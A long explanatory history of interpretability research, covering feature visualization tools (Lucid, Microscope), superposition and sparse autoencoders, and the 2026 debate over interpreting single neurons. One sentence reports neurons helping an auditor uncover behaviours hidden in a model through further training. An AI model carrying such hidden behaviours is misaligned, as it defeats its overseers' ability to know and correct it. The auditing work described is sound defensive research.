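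The amount of computation is another obstacle. The program needs a new search for every feature, whereas one pass through a large text collection can find examples for thousands of features. Thompson and colleagues describe such examples as the usual way to interpret features in language models, citing two 2023 papers that former Circuits authors co-wrote at Anthropic and OpenAI. Research on the search method continues on a smaller scale. *ContextBench* (2025) provides a standard test of methods for finding fluent text that activates a chosen feature, and it recommends targeting sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons because they are more precise.

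### Whether the method failed before its users left

Only Borowski and colleagues' study could have influenced the departures of December 2020, and there is no sign that it did. The study thanks Olah for clarifications on Distill's Slack, so he knew about it. It found that feature visualization worked well above chance on InceptionV1, and his group already followed the recommended remedy of looking at photographs too. In March 2021 his former colleagues published new versions of feature visualization for CLIP. Five months later Olah still called the method "very effective".

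The more serious criticism came after the group had moved on. The test of causal understanding appeared in June 2021, the problems with vision transformers in December 2022, and the fooling circuits, the proofs and the comparison of nine models in mid-2023. The weaknesses already existed, and members of the group may have privately noticed some of them. But they worked mainly on InceptionV1, the network for which the recipe worked best, so they were less likely than most to run into its limits on newer designs.

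The Circuits researchers, then, first turned their attention away from feature visualization. Its technical limits help explain why they didn't carry it over to language models, where examples from real text were easier to find and use. In vision, the 2017 recipe is now outdated for many models, and photographs better show how a neuron responds to ordinary images. The broader method is still in use because researchers kept fixing its problems, and because photographs can't show how a network responds to something that nobody has photographed.

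## The Lucid library and OpenAI Microscope

Lucid, the library Google released in 2018 for making feature visualizations, no longer runs in the free online service its tutorials were written for. The method still works, and several people have rewritten it for newer software. There is much less evidence about OpenAI Microscope, the website that displayed finished pictures of neurons. Its last documented addition dates from early 2021, and it is unclear whether the site is still online.

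### What Lucid did for a researcher

Lucid supplied the parts of feature visualization that are awkward to program from scratch, such as the conversion between waves and pixels and the random shifts and rotations. In its tutorial, a user loads a model, names a layer and a neuron, and gets a picture. Researchers could also replace one part without changing the rest, for example to generate an image that excites a whole layer. By version 0.3, the same commands worked on 27 vision models, which made it easier to check whether a finding about InceptionV1 held for other models.

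Lucid's instructions link to notebooks, documents that combine explanations with runnable code. Several accompany Distill articles, including *Feature Visualization*. The notebooks ran in Google Colab, a service that executes code on Google's computers, so a reader could change the neuron number and make a new picture without installing anything.

In 2019 researchers at Google and OpenAI used the same tools to make activation atlases, which map what a layer's neurons represent in combination. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, the Distill article that introduced them, describes how to make one:

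1. Researchers run a large collection of images through the network and record how strongly the neurons of one layer respond.
2. A program places similar sets of responses close together on a flat map and divides the map into a grid.
3. For each square, the program averages the responses and uses feature visualization to generate an image that would produce a similar pattern.

OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes an atlas that showed how a network told woks from frying pans. The network had picked up on the shape of the pans, but it also treated noodles as evidence for a wok. When the researchers added noodles to the corner of an image, they fooled the network 45% of the time. Other attacks that people designed from the atlases succeeded up to 93% of the time. These tests are better evidence than the atlas alone, because the researchers used the atlas to predict a mistake and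 then caused it.

### What Microscope added

With Lucid, a researcher still had to make each picture, which took minutes. OpenAI estimated that systematically visualizing neural networks could take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. For Microscope, OpenAI made the pictures once for eight or nine models (the announcement gives both numbers) and put them online in April 2020, so looking up a neuron took seconds. It called this speed essential to the Circuits group's discovery of unexpected features such as high-low frequency detectors.

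InfoQ (2020) reported that visitors to the site could see generated pictures, the dataset images that made a neuron fire most strongly, and plots of the neuron's response to families of artificial images.

Every neuron also had its own link, which showed readers exactly which neuron a claim was about and let them check the claim. A neuron's number identifies it only within one version of a model, and OpenAI counted five versions of InceptionV1 in use. OpenAI described the site's main value as providing "persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term comparison, according to The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020).

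### How Lucid stopped working

Lucid depends on version 1 of Google's TensorFlow library. Version 2, released in 2019, lacks components that Lucid uses, and the maintainers never rewrote Lucid to work with it. Instead, they told Colab users to add a one-line command to select version 1. They also warned that Lucid was research code and that, as volunteers, they couldn't offer much technical support.

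The code is on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Users report problems there as "issues" and propose changes as "pull requests", which a maintainer has to approve. The repository, Colab's notes and some indexing services together give this sequence:

- 27 March 2020: Colab is due to start loading TensorFlow 2 by default, according to the title of an issue in Ecosyste.ms' *tensorflow/lucid issues and pull requests*. The one-line command keeps Lucid usable.
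- Between 14 January and 3 June 2021: Chelsea Voss and Gabriel Goh submit the last pull requests listed from members of the Circuits team. Voss's fixes a display problem in the Firefox browser, and Goh's adds CLIP.
- 19 March 2021: Lucid's last release, version 0.3.10, comes out, according to the software-security company Snyk.
- 11 August 2022: Colab drops support for TensorFlow 1, as Google Colab's *Release notes* record, so the command no longer works.
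- 6 December 2022: Colab upgrades to version 3.8 of the Python programming language, keeping the older setup available until the middle of the month.
- 26 January 2023: An outside contributor opens a pull request to make Lucid work with TensorFlow 2 and run on Colab again. Nobody accepts it.
- 6 February 2023: Someone uploads changes to the repository for the last time, according to Ecosyste.ms.
- Around August 2023: A user opens an issue titled "Lucid library maintenance".
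- 9 November 2023: An account called CodeSmileBot opens the last issue, about a line of code that doesn't specify its data types.
- 10 April 2024: The owner archives Lucid, which makes the repository read-only.

The Python upgrade broke the manual installs of TensorFlow 1 that some users had relied on. In *Installing TensorFlow 1.x on Google Colab December 2022* (2022), a user whose notebooks needed version 1.15 wrote that a single command had installed it the week before. That command downloaded a file for Python 3.7, and TensorFlow 1.15 has no official version for Python 3.8. After the upgrade, anyone who wanted to run Lucid's original notebooks had to set up an old version of Python, most likely on their own computer.

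The February 2023 upload is weak evidence of a revival. Ecosyste.ms records the upload's date but not its contents. Snyk lists Lucid's last change as about as old as its last release, so the upload may not have changed the main version of the code.

Users also reported failures unrelated to TensorFlow, including dead links and missing pictures. One user submitted replacements for images and data that the notebooks could no longer load. Copying code does not preserve the files it loads from a server.

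### Whether Microscope is still online

OpenAI planned to add more models and techniques to Microscope within months of its launch. The only later addition on record is CLIP, for the March 2021 study. The site still worked around October 2021, when a student used one of its images to check their own code.

There appears to be no closing notice or dated list of updates for the site. There is no record of when it was last updated or of its status in December 2026.

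Microscope is also harder for outsiders to restore than Lucid. Lucid's licence lets anyone copy and repair the code. OpenAI encouraged people to reuse Microscope's pictures too, so someone can rebuild the site elsewhere, but links in old articles would still point to OpenAI's address, and only OpenAI can keep those links working.

### What users did next

Some users had left Lucid before its authors did. Swee Kiat Lim, one of the nine Circuits authors, adapted it to PyTorch under the name Lucent. According to the package archive piwheels, Lucent was first released on 21 May 2020, seven months before Olah left OpenAI. It uses nearly the same commands as Lucid and includes InceptionV1, so researchers could repeat much of the old work in PyTorch. According to its instructions, Lucent is "pre-alpha", meaning a very early version, and has no affiliation with Lucid's authors.

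Others stayed with TensorFlow. Luna is a separate package, inspired by Lucid, that its developers built for TensorFlow 2.

Basic feature visualization needs very little code. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a course project from about October 2021, was an attempt to understand the method without relying on a large library, when almost every tutorial used Lucid. It borrows most of its code from Google's DeepDream notebook, which makes images in a similar way, and applies it to VGG19, another convolutional network. The program takes only ten steps and ran in about a minute on a laptop without a graphics processor.

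The author then compared one result with Microscope's picture of the same neuron, the kind of check Microscope was meant for, and found them "not identical, but clearly the same feature". A match on one neuron is weak evidence about harder cases, and the short program leaves out the random transformations and other safeguards that the 2017 recipe uses to suppress noise. But the match does show that the basic method didn't depend on Lucid or TensorFlow 1.

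Two later projects copied Microscope's format. The *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covers 2,560 neurons in a version of CLIP, with up to 100 photographs for each and pictures made with Lucid. Devkar published an "Inception V1 Microscope" covering 5,804 neurons, apparently in mid-2026, more than five years after the Circuits thread ended. Its pages, such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, are designed to show a generated picture, the ten photographs that activate the neuron most strongly, and the part of each photograph responsible. The pages also include a caution that this evidence doesn't give a neuron a definitive label. Devkar gives no reason for building the site, so its existence doesn't prove that OpenAI's is gone.

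### The language-model counterparts

The library TransformerLens took over much of Lucid's role for people who study language models. Neel Nanda, one of the main contributors to Anthropic's first transformer paper, released it in 2022 after leaving the company. It loads many open language models and gives their parts consistent names, as Lucid did for vision models. A researcher can record the output of every attention head and neuron as the model processes a sentence, then change one of those values and see how the model's prediction changes.

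Lucid is mainly for finding an input that excites a neuron, whereas TransformerLens is mainly for tracing how a model processes a text the researcher has chosen. A vision researcher who wanted to trace how a model processes an image couldn't simply switch to TransformerLens, which is partly why others later built a vision counterpart called Prisma.

Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin started in 2023, is closer to Microscope. It gives each neuron or sparse autoencoder feature its own page, with the passages of text that activate it most. Visitors can also type in their own sentence to see whether the feature responds. *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions* describes such a test for a direction in a language model that seemed to stand for "red". The direction responded to the sentence "My favorite color is crimson", though slightly less than it had to a passage copied from the top examples. A search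 for single neurons that responded to red gave much worse results.

Catalogues of strong examples have been criticised for showing only the extremes. Being able to test new text answers that complaint, but interpreting the results still takes judgement. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that visualizations take human effort to interpret and make it easy to overgeneralise, so researchers should support them with experiments. This applies equally to text and images.

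Links are also more complicated for language models than they were for InceptionV1, whose five versions had already caused confusion. A neuron stays the same as long as its model does, but an autoencoder's features also depend on its training, and two autoencoders for the same layer can divide its activity differently. A Neuronpedia link therefore has to specify the autoencoder as well as the model.

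### Why nobody repaired Lucid

Lucid broke for lack of maintenance. Its last release came out 17 months before Colab removed TensorFlow 1, so maintenance had already slowed or stopped when the notebooks broke. The method worked again once people ported it to other software. In January 2023 someone offered the maintainers the fix Lucid needed, but they had not accepted it when the repository closed.

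The move to language models can't explain why the maintainers didn't port Lucid to TensorFlow 2 earlier. Users were reporting problems with the new version by 2020, when the Circuits thread was at its busiest. The maintainers settled for the one-line command, a sensible choice for a small research group because a rewrite would have taken time and produced no new findings. They were already struggling to handle outside help. In 2020, a contributor who had fixed a notebook and the maintainer Ludwig Schubert got stuck on an automatic check that every author had consented to the change. A copy of the discussion shows them trying to work out whose consent was missing, and the pull request was still open four years later.

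OpenAI had another reason to abandon Lucid. In January 2020 it announced that it was standardising on PyTorch. Even if the whole team had kept working on vision, it might have replaced Lucid with Lucent or a new library of its own. The outdated software Lucid was built on is therefore a separate technical cause, though it affected the program rather than the method.

Lost attention better explains why nobody did the work after 2021. By 2023 Olah, Goh and Nick Cammarata had all turned to language models. Users were losing interest too, as the repository's numbering shows. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, which reached 277 on 14 January 2021, 286 on 3 June 2021, 305 on 26 January 2023 and 308 on 9 November 2023. That is about two new items a month in early 2021, one a month over the next year and a half, and only three in the nine months after that. The counts are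 small, and one enthusiast opened six of the 19 items in the middle period. The breakdown must also have caused some of the final drop, since people don't report bugs in software they have given up on. But the slowdown began more than a year before Colab removed TensorFlow 1.

Lucent is a useful comparison because, as a PyTorch port, it removed the main technical obstacle, Lucid's dependence on TensorFlow. Its last release listed by piwheels came out on 1 May 2021, six weeks after Lucid's, though its documentation credits Tom Lieberum with later development. At least one of the people looking after Lucent was already building tools for language models. In a comment on the 50-line program, this person, who had written documentation for a version of Lucent, also recommended Anthropic's work on transformers and their own transformer tool, Unseal.

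TransformerLens's founder also stopped working on it day to day, but other developers took over its maintenance. Lucid had more than 4,600 stars from GitHub users and more than 650 forks, which are copies that people can modify, but none of those people took over the original. If an active group of vision researchers had depended on Lucid every day, someone would probably have accepted the 2023 repair or started a well-supported replacement.

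Less is known about Microscope, but OpenAI could still build such a site. In June 2024, two months after Lucid's owner archived the library, OpenAI released an interactive viewer for features it had found in its language models with sparse autoencoders. The programmer Simon Willison described a home page of highlighted features and a button that opened one of 65,536 features at random. OpenAI was still willing to fund a public catalogue of what a network represents, but by then it had chosen to catalogue language models.

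## Single neurons as the unit of study

Most of the vision work assumed that a person can make sense of a neuron on its own. Olah and colleagues wrote in *Zoom In* that thousands of hours studying individual neurons had persuaded them that the typical one is understandable, though another direction in the layer is sometimes better to study. They knew that some researchers considered meaningful neurons almost too obvious to discuss, while others thought that networks mostly detect textures and that their colleagues had misread neurons that seemed meaningful.

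The Circuits researchers knew from the start that polysemantic neurons were the exception, because 4e:55, a neuron for cats and cars, had already appeared in *Feature Visualization* in 2017. The pictures generated for this neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that it isn't detecting a visual property that cats and cars share. *Zoom In* suggested two remedies, unfolding a trained network and training networks so that polysemantic neurons don't form.

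Later studies found problems with treating single neurons as the unit of study, even in vision. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, published in 2025, examines AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It compares single neurons with principal components, the combinations of neurons along which a layer's activity varies most, and finds that explanations based on neurons are less complete and harder to understand. Gorton had already used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors in InceptionV1 that no single neuron contained. Both results came years after the Circuits group left vision, so they can't have prompted the move.

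### Why neurons seemed unreadable in language models

The problem became serious in 2021, when Olah's group at Anthropic could interpret few MLP neurons in its transformers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". One neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Olah recalled in a July 2025 Anthropic update that the group could not separate such mixtures when it wrote its first transformer paper, so it described models through the eigenvalues of their matrices.

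OpenAI tested neurons on a much larger scale in May 2023. Bills and colleagues applied the same procedure to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model from 2019:

1. GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and some text, and estimated how active the neuron would be on each token.
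3. A program compared the estimates with the real activations. A score of 1 meant that they rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 meant that they were unrelated.

Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who started the project, wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the team's most generous measure.

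A neuron with a low score may still be meaningful, because GPT-4 could have missed the pattern, described it badly or failed to apply a good description to new text. But the test gave researchers little reason to keep studying neurons one at a time.

### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for these mixtures was superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to store three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature its own direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

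A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activity, h, is the sum of the directions of the features present. To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies h by that feature's direction, entry by entry, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Features present | h | Totals for A, B, C | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
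| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5 in the first row is interference, which arises because any two of the directions have a dot product of −0.5, rather than the 0 of perpendicular directions. When only one feature is present, the cut-off removes the interference. When two are present, the interference halves both readings, and when all three are present, they cancel out.

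The scheme therefore works well only if the features are rare. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 5% of the cases where any is present. That share rises to 57% if each is present half the time.

The two neurons would be confusing to study separately. The first neuron's activation rises for A and falls for B or C, while the second's rises for B and falls for C. Larger layers can store much more this way. A layer with n neurons has only n perpendicular directions, but Olah and colleagues pointed out that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

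Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn by themselves to store more features than they have dimensions. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

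This proved that superposition can happen, but not that it explains neurons like 4e:55. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible cause. If a layer of two neurons represents two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and the layer isn't storing more features than it has neurons.

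In 2022, Anthropic also tried the second remedy from *Zoom In* by changing the function that MLP neurons apply to their inputs. With this change, a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60% of neurons, up from 35%. The model performed as well as before, but the change may have made other features harder to find.

### How a sparse autoencoder recovers features

A sparse autoencoder follows the first remedy and unfolds a layer after training. It takes the layer's activity h, turns it into a longer list of feature activations f, and tries to rebuild h from that list:

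f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, usually scaled to length 1. Training adjusts all four over very many examples to reduce the loss. The first part of the loss measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds h. The second part adds up the feature activations, which can't be negative, so it penalizes using many features at once. The number λ sets the weight of this second part.

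In the example above, h is (0.5, 0.87) when A and B are present. An autoencoder that has learned the three directions could rebuild h exactly as 1 × A + 1 × B or as 2 × A + 2 × B + 1 × C, because the three directions sum to zero. The activations total 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the first has the lower loss. It also gives A and B their full strength instead of half. An actual autoencoder only approximates this solution, because it computes each feature in a single step.

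The penalty also tends to make the autoencoder underestimate feature activations. If only A is present and λ is 0.1, an activation of 0.95 gives a slightly lower loss (0.0975) than the correct value of 1 (0.1). If the autoencoder has a spare fourth feature and A and B often occur together, it can also cut the penalty from 2 to 1 by giving the pair its own direction.

The method assumes that a layer represents several things at once by adding their directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) tested this with pictures of a dog, a cat and the two together. The network's response to the joint picture resembled the sum of its responses to the separate pictures, and this held across ten further examples. The pixels didn't sum in the same way.

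Anthropic's 2023 paper applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The version it examined most closely had 4,096 features, including some for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A rater scored the model's neurons and the features on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12.

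The features had problems too. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing a layer's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit would require autoencoders at several layers, which could reduce performance further. Bushnaq thought many people had missed the problem because papers reported the rise in loss on a scale that made it look small. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questioned whether a list of features could capture everything a model computes.

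### Cammarata's case for neurons

Some researchers had never stopped studying neurons. In November 2025, a team at the research lab Transluce built circuits directly from MLP neurons and found that about 100 were enough to control how a model matched verbs to their subjects. The larger change came a year later, when Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its original evidence.

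Part of that evidence was an example *Zoom In* had used to introduce superposition, in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over dog neurons. Cammarata found this circuit with Olah in 2019 and thought it stored the car feature for later neurons to recover. The 2026 essay withdraws that reading because no later neuron recovers the feature from the dog neurons. Cammarata never saw a second circuit of this kind and knows of no published one.

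The Circuits group could interpret almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with design changes that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. With the same size and training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Smaller and larger versions, spanning a 300-fold range in size, were also broadly interpretable. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one had several for particular kinds of car. If unrelated features shared neurons because the network lacked space, the small versions should have had many more neurons that responded to unrelated features.

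This is strong evidence that a vision model doesn't need polysemantic neurons to work well, but weaker evidence about the original InceptionV1, which has a different design. Cammarata retrained that older design and watched the least readable neurons develop. They began responding to neighbouring subjects rather than arbitrary ones. Readable neurons also don't rule out features that exist only across several neurons, like the curve detectors Gorton found.

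Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing and later comes to detect related things as well. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

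#### The 90% estimate

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. GPT-2's neurons give almost nothing but positive values, but a neuron in a newer model multiplies two numbers together:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

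Here x is the list of numbers at the current position in the text, and g and u are the neuron's two sets of weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor can make the activation strongly positive or negative, with opposite effects on the rest of the model.

Counting positive and negative responses separately makes sense for such neurons, but it also makes them look more selective. In the three-feature example, the second neuron goes up for B and down for C. It responds to two features but only one in each direction, even though the layer is using superposition.

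The estimate also depends on which activation levels are counted. A neuron may respond to the *Titanic* when it fires most strongly, and to other voyages and steam engines when it fires more weakly. Whether those count as one concept or several is partly subjective. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and included the number partly because early readers wanted one. The estimate is still far higher than the 1.7% from 2023, and no reasonable threshold seems likely to explain a gap that large.

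### Tests of what neurons do

Three papers from November 2026 report more experiments. In one of them, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides each layer's neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. They concluded that a neuron matters mainly when it is strongly active, which is also when people can describe it best.

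AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A second model used these descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random passages have nothing to do with the neuron. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had estimated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that any replacement could have undone. The agents could also write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

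Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. They claim that most neurons have one computational role, or one that matters far more than their other roles, and that the remaining neurons have few enough roles to list.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. For example, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in passages about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description based only on the neuron's inputs didn't mention the name.

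Each MLP neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running total. Shone and Dunlap translated these lists into words with the J-lens, an Anthropic technique for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

They tested two other objections to studying single neurons by intervening in the model. When they moved neurons' outputs to different layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them, so layers don't each use their own encoding. They usually had to switch off many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, which means that facts are spread across neurons. Those neurons generally stood for related concepts, though, so a researcher can still interpret them.

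The 1% figure relies on the J-lens, and Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some of the text positions used to build the lens contribute very noisy measurements. Anthropic also introduced an improved version. The figure applies to a narrower question than Cammarata's, because a neuron could add one concept in one passage and a different one in the next without adding both together.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, asked whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model through further training. These results matter because neurons are already part of a model,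 whereas a sparse autoencoder has to be trained for each model.

### Replies to the new evidence

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published on 28 November by the LessWrong account inneratom-ai (2026), is the most detailed criticism so far. It tested 23 open models because Goodfire's sparsity figures covered only one. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

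In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. Larger models may therefore be harder to understand as a whole even if their neurons are perfectly readable, because each prediction involves more neurons.

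Goodfire had also left untouched the expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, its test kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brought this down to 12%, so the model is still sparse, though less so than the 7.8% figure suggests. Bushnaq's warning about small-looking rises in loss applies here too, so 2.9% may be a greater loss of ability than it sounds.

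In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from how the models sort tokens among their experts. inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in Goodfire's model, where the sorting depends less on the token itself. The authors also had not tested the 90% estimate, though they planned a labelling study to do so.

Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), concerns the texts on which neurons are studied. Safety researchers most want to understand models in unfamiliar situations, where unexpected behaviour may appear. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary writing might not look simple on nonsense, on prompts designed to break a model's rules, or on a pattern the model has to learn from the prompt itself. testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work and asks for tests on such material.

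Goodfire's view has some support from outside the company. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks superposition occurs in the list of numbers that layers pass to one another rather than in the neurons. That list is usually much shorter than a layer's set of neurons, so it needs more compression. Linsefors also argues that superposition in every part of a model would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth the effort. If this is right, sparse autoencoders could still be useful for the shared list even though the neurons are readable without them.

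Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that researchers use several standards for deciding whether a unit has a single meaning. They may require it to respond to similar inputs, to have a short description or to play one causal role, and the same unit can meet one standard and fail another. The "John" neuron, for example, has a single meaning when judged by its output but not when judged by its inputs. The raters of 2023 looked mainly at what activated a neuron, whereas the 2026 studies gave much more weight to what it does, so some of the improvement comes from the change in standard.

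### Whether the neuron failed or the tools did

Researchers had a technical reason to stop studying language models one neuron at a time. The neurons were already hard to interpret in 2021, two years before sparse autoencoders offered a practical alternative, and they did poorly in both of the large tests in 2023. Cammarata and Goh were still trying to explain neurons at OpenAI when they got the poor scores, so a loss of attention can't account for the results. In vision models, studying single neurons was still producing results when the group left, and nobody had shown that it failed there.

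The 2026 results partly reverse the conclusion about language models. They come from two companies and rely on interventions as well as people's impressions of text. But Cammarata is an author of both Goodfire studies, the main estimate is preliminary, and the first outside test found that the amount to be explained still grows with the size of the model.

It is also unclear what changed. The 2023 tests used a one-layer model and GPT-2, while those of 2026 used much larger and newer models, better ways of measuring a neuron's effects, and AI agents that could run experiments on thousands of neurons. Cammarata credits both the models and the tools. Applying the 2026 methods to GPT-2 would help separate the two explanations. If its neurons turned out to be readable, that would suggest researchers gave up on them in 2023 because their methods were too weak. If not, the decision was right for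 the models of the time, and later models happened to be easier to read.

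## How far research attention moved from vision to language

Only a few people moved from InceptionV1 to language models in 2021, so their careers are weak evidence about interpretability research as a whole. The wider field also turned towards language in the same years, but much of its growth came from people who had never worked on image models. They joined others who had been studying language models for years before the Circuits researchers began.

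### What publication counts can show

Vision led language by more than three to one in citations at ICML 2020, according to an analysis Saphra published in 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe take this lead as a sign that machine-learning researchers saw vision results as core science and language as an application. The figure covers machine learning in general, not interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe give no comparable figure for a later year, so it shows where vision stood before the shift but not how far the balance changed.

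In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) counted the publications listed under "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, an index of academic papers. There were 3 for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. The index listed 1,963 papers on "explainable artificial intelligence" for 2024, so mechanistic interpretability was growing fast but was still a tiny part of the academic literature.

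These counts miss some relevant papers and include some irrelevant ones. Many researchers do this kind of work without using the term, and biologists, physicists and engineers use similar words for something else. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched PubMed, a medical database, they mostly found papers about medicine. Academic indexes also miss blogs and forums, where most of the field's work appeared until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Some people in the field opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. The indexes are therefore least reliable for 2021 and 2022, the years that matter most.

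The counts also don't separate studies of image models from those of language models, so they can't measure a shift from one to the other. Measuring it reliably would require sorting the papers and forum posts by the kind of model they examine.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's list of milestones in the field gives a rough indication of how far attention moved. Only one of its eleven entries from 2020 to 2023, the Circuits researchers' work on InceptionV1, concerns an image model. Two of the three entries for 2020 already concern language models. The list reflects two authors' judgement of importance and omits vision studies such as Fel and colleagues' repair of feature visualization, so it is better evidence of which work became influential than of how many people worked on each kind of model.

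### The dispute with language researchers

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been publishing studies of the internals of neural networks since at least 2016. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the association gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. By then these researchers had linked single neurons to sentiment and grammar and examined what attention heads do. They had also trained "probes", small classifiers that test whether a network's internal activity contains certain information, such as a sentence's grammatical structure.

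Researchers had also found problems with these methods. Many probes, for example, seemed to extract more information from random representations than from those of a trained network, which suggested that the probes had learned part of the task themselves.

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe what happened next as a historical accident. The Circuits researchers had developed their approach in vision, where saliency maps dominated and tracing circuits was new. They then applied it to language models without engaging the researchers already working on language, even though their goals and methods were now "a direct continuation of the existing field". Many of those who joined them came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they worried that language models might threaten human survival. The two groups read different websites and attended different meetings, so many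 NLP researchers didn't know the other community existed.

The objections came mostly on social media in 2023 and 2024. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that a paper on controlling language models had ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better methods to compare against. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing.

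In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one input, replaces part of its internal activity with activity saved from another input, and checks whether the answer changes. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited the technique to a paper on editing facts in language models, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use in neural networks to two papers from 2020. Popular guides often began their reviews of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who relied on them would also have missed earlier warnings about the methods they were about to use.

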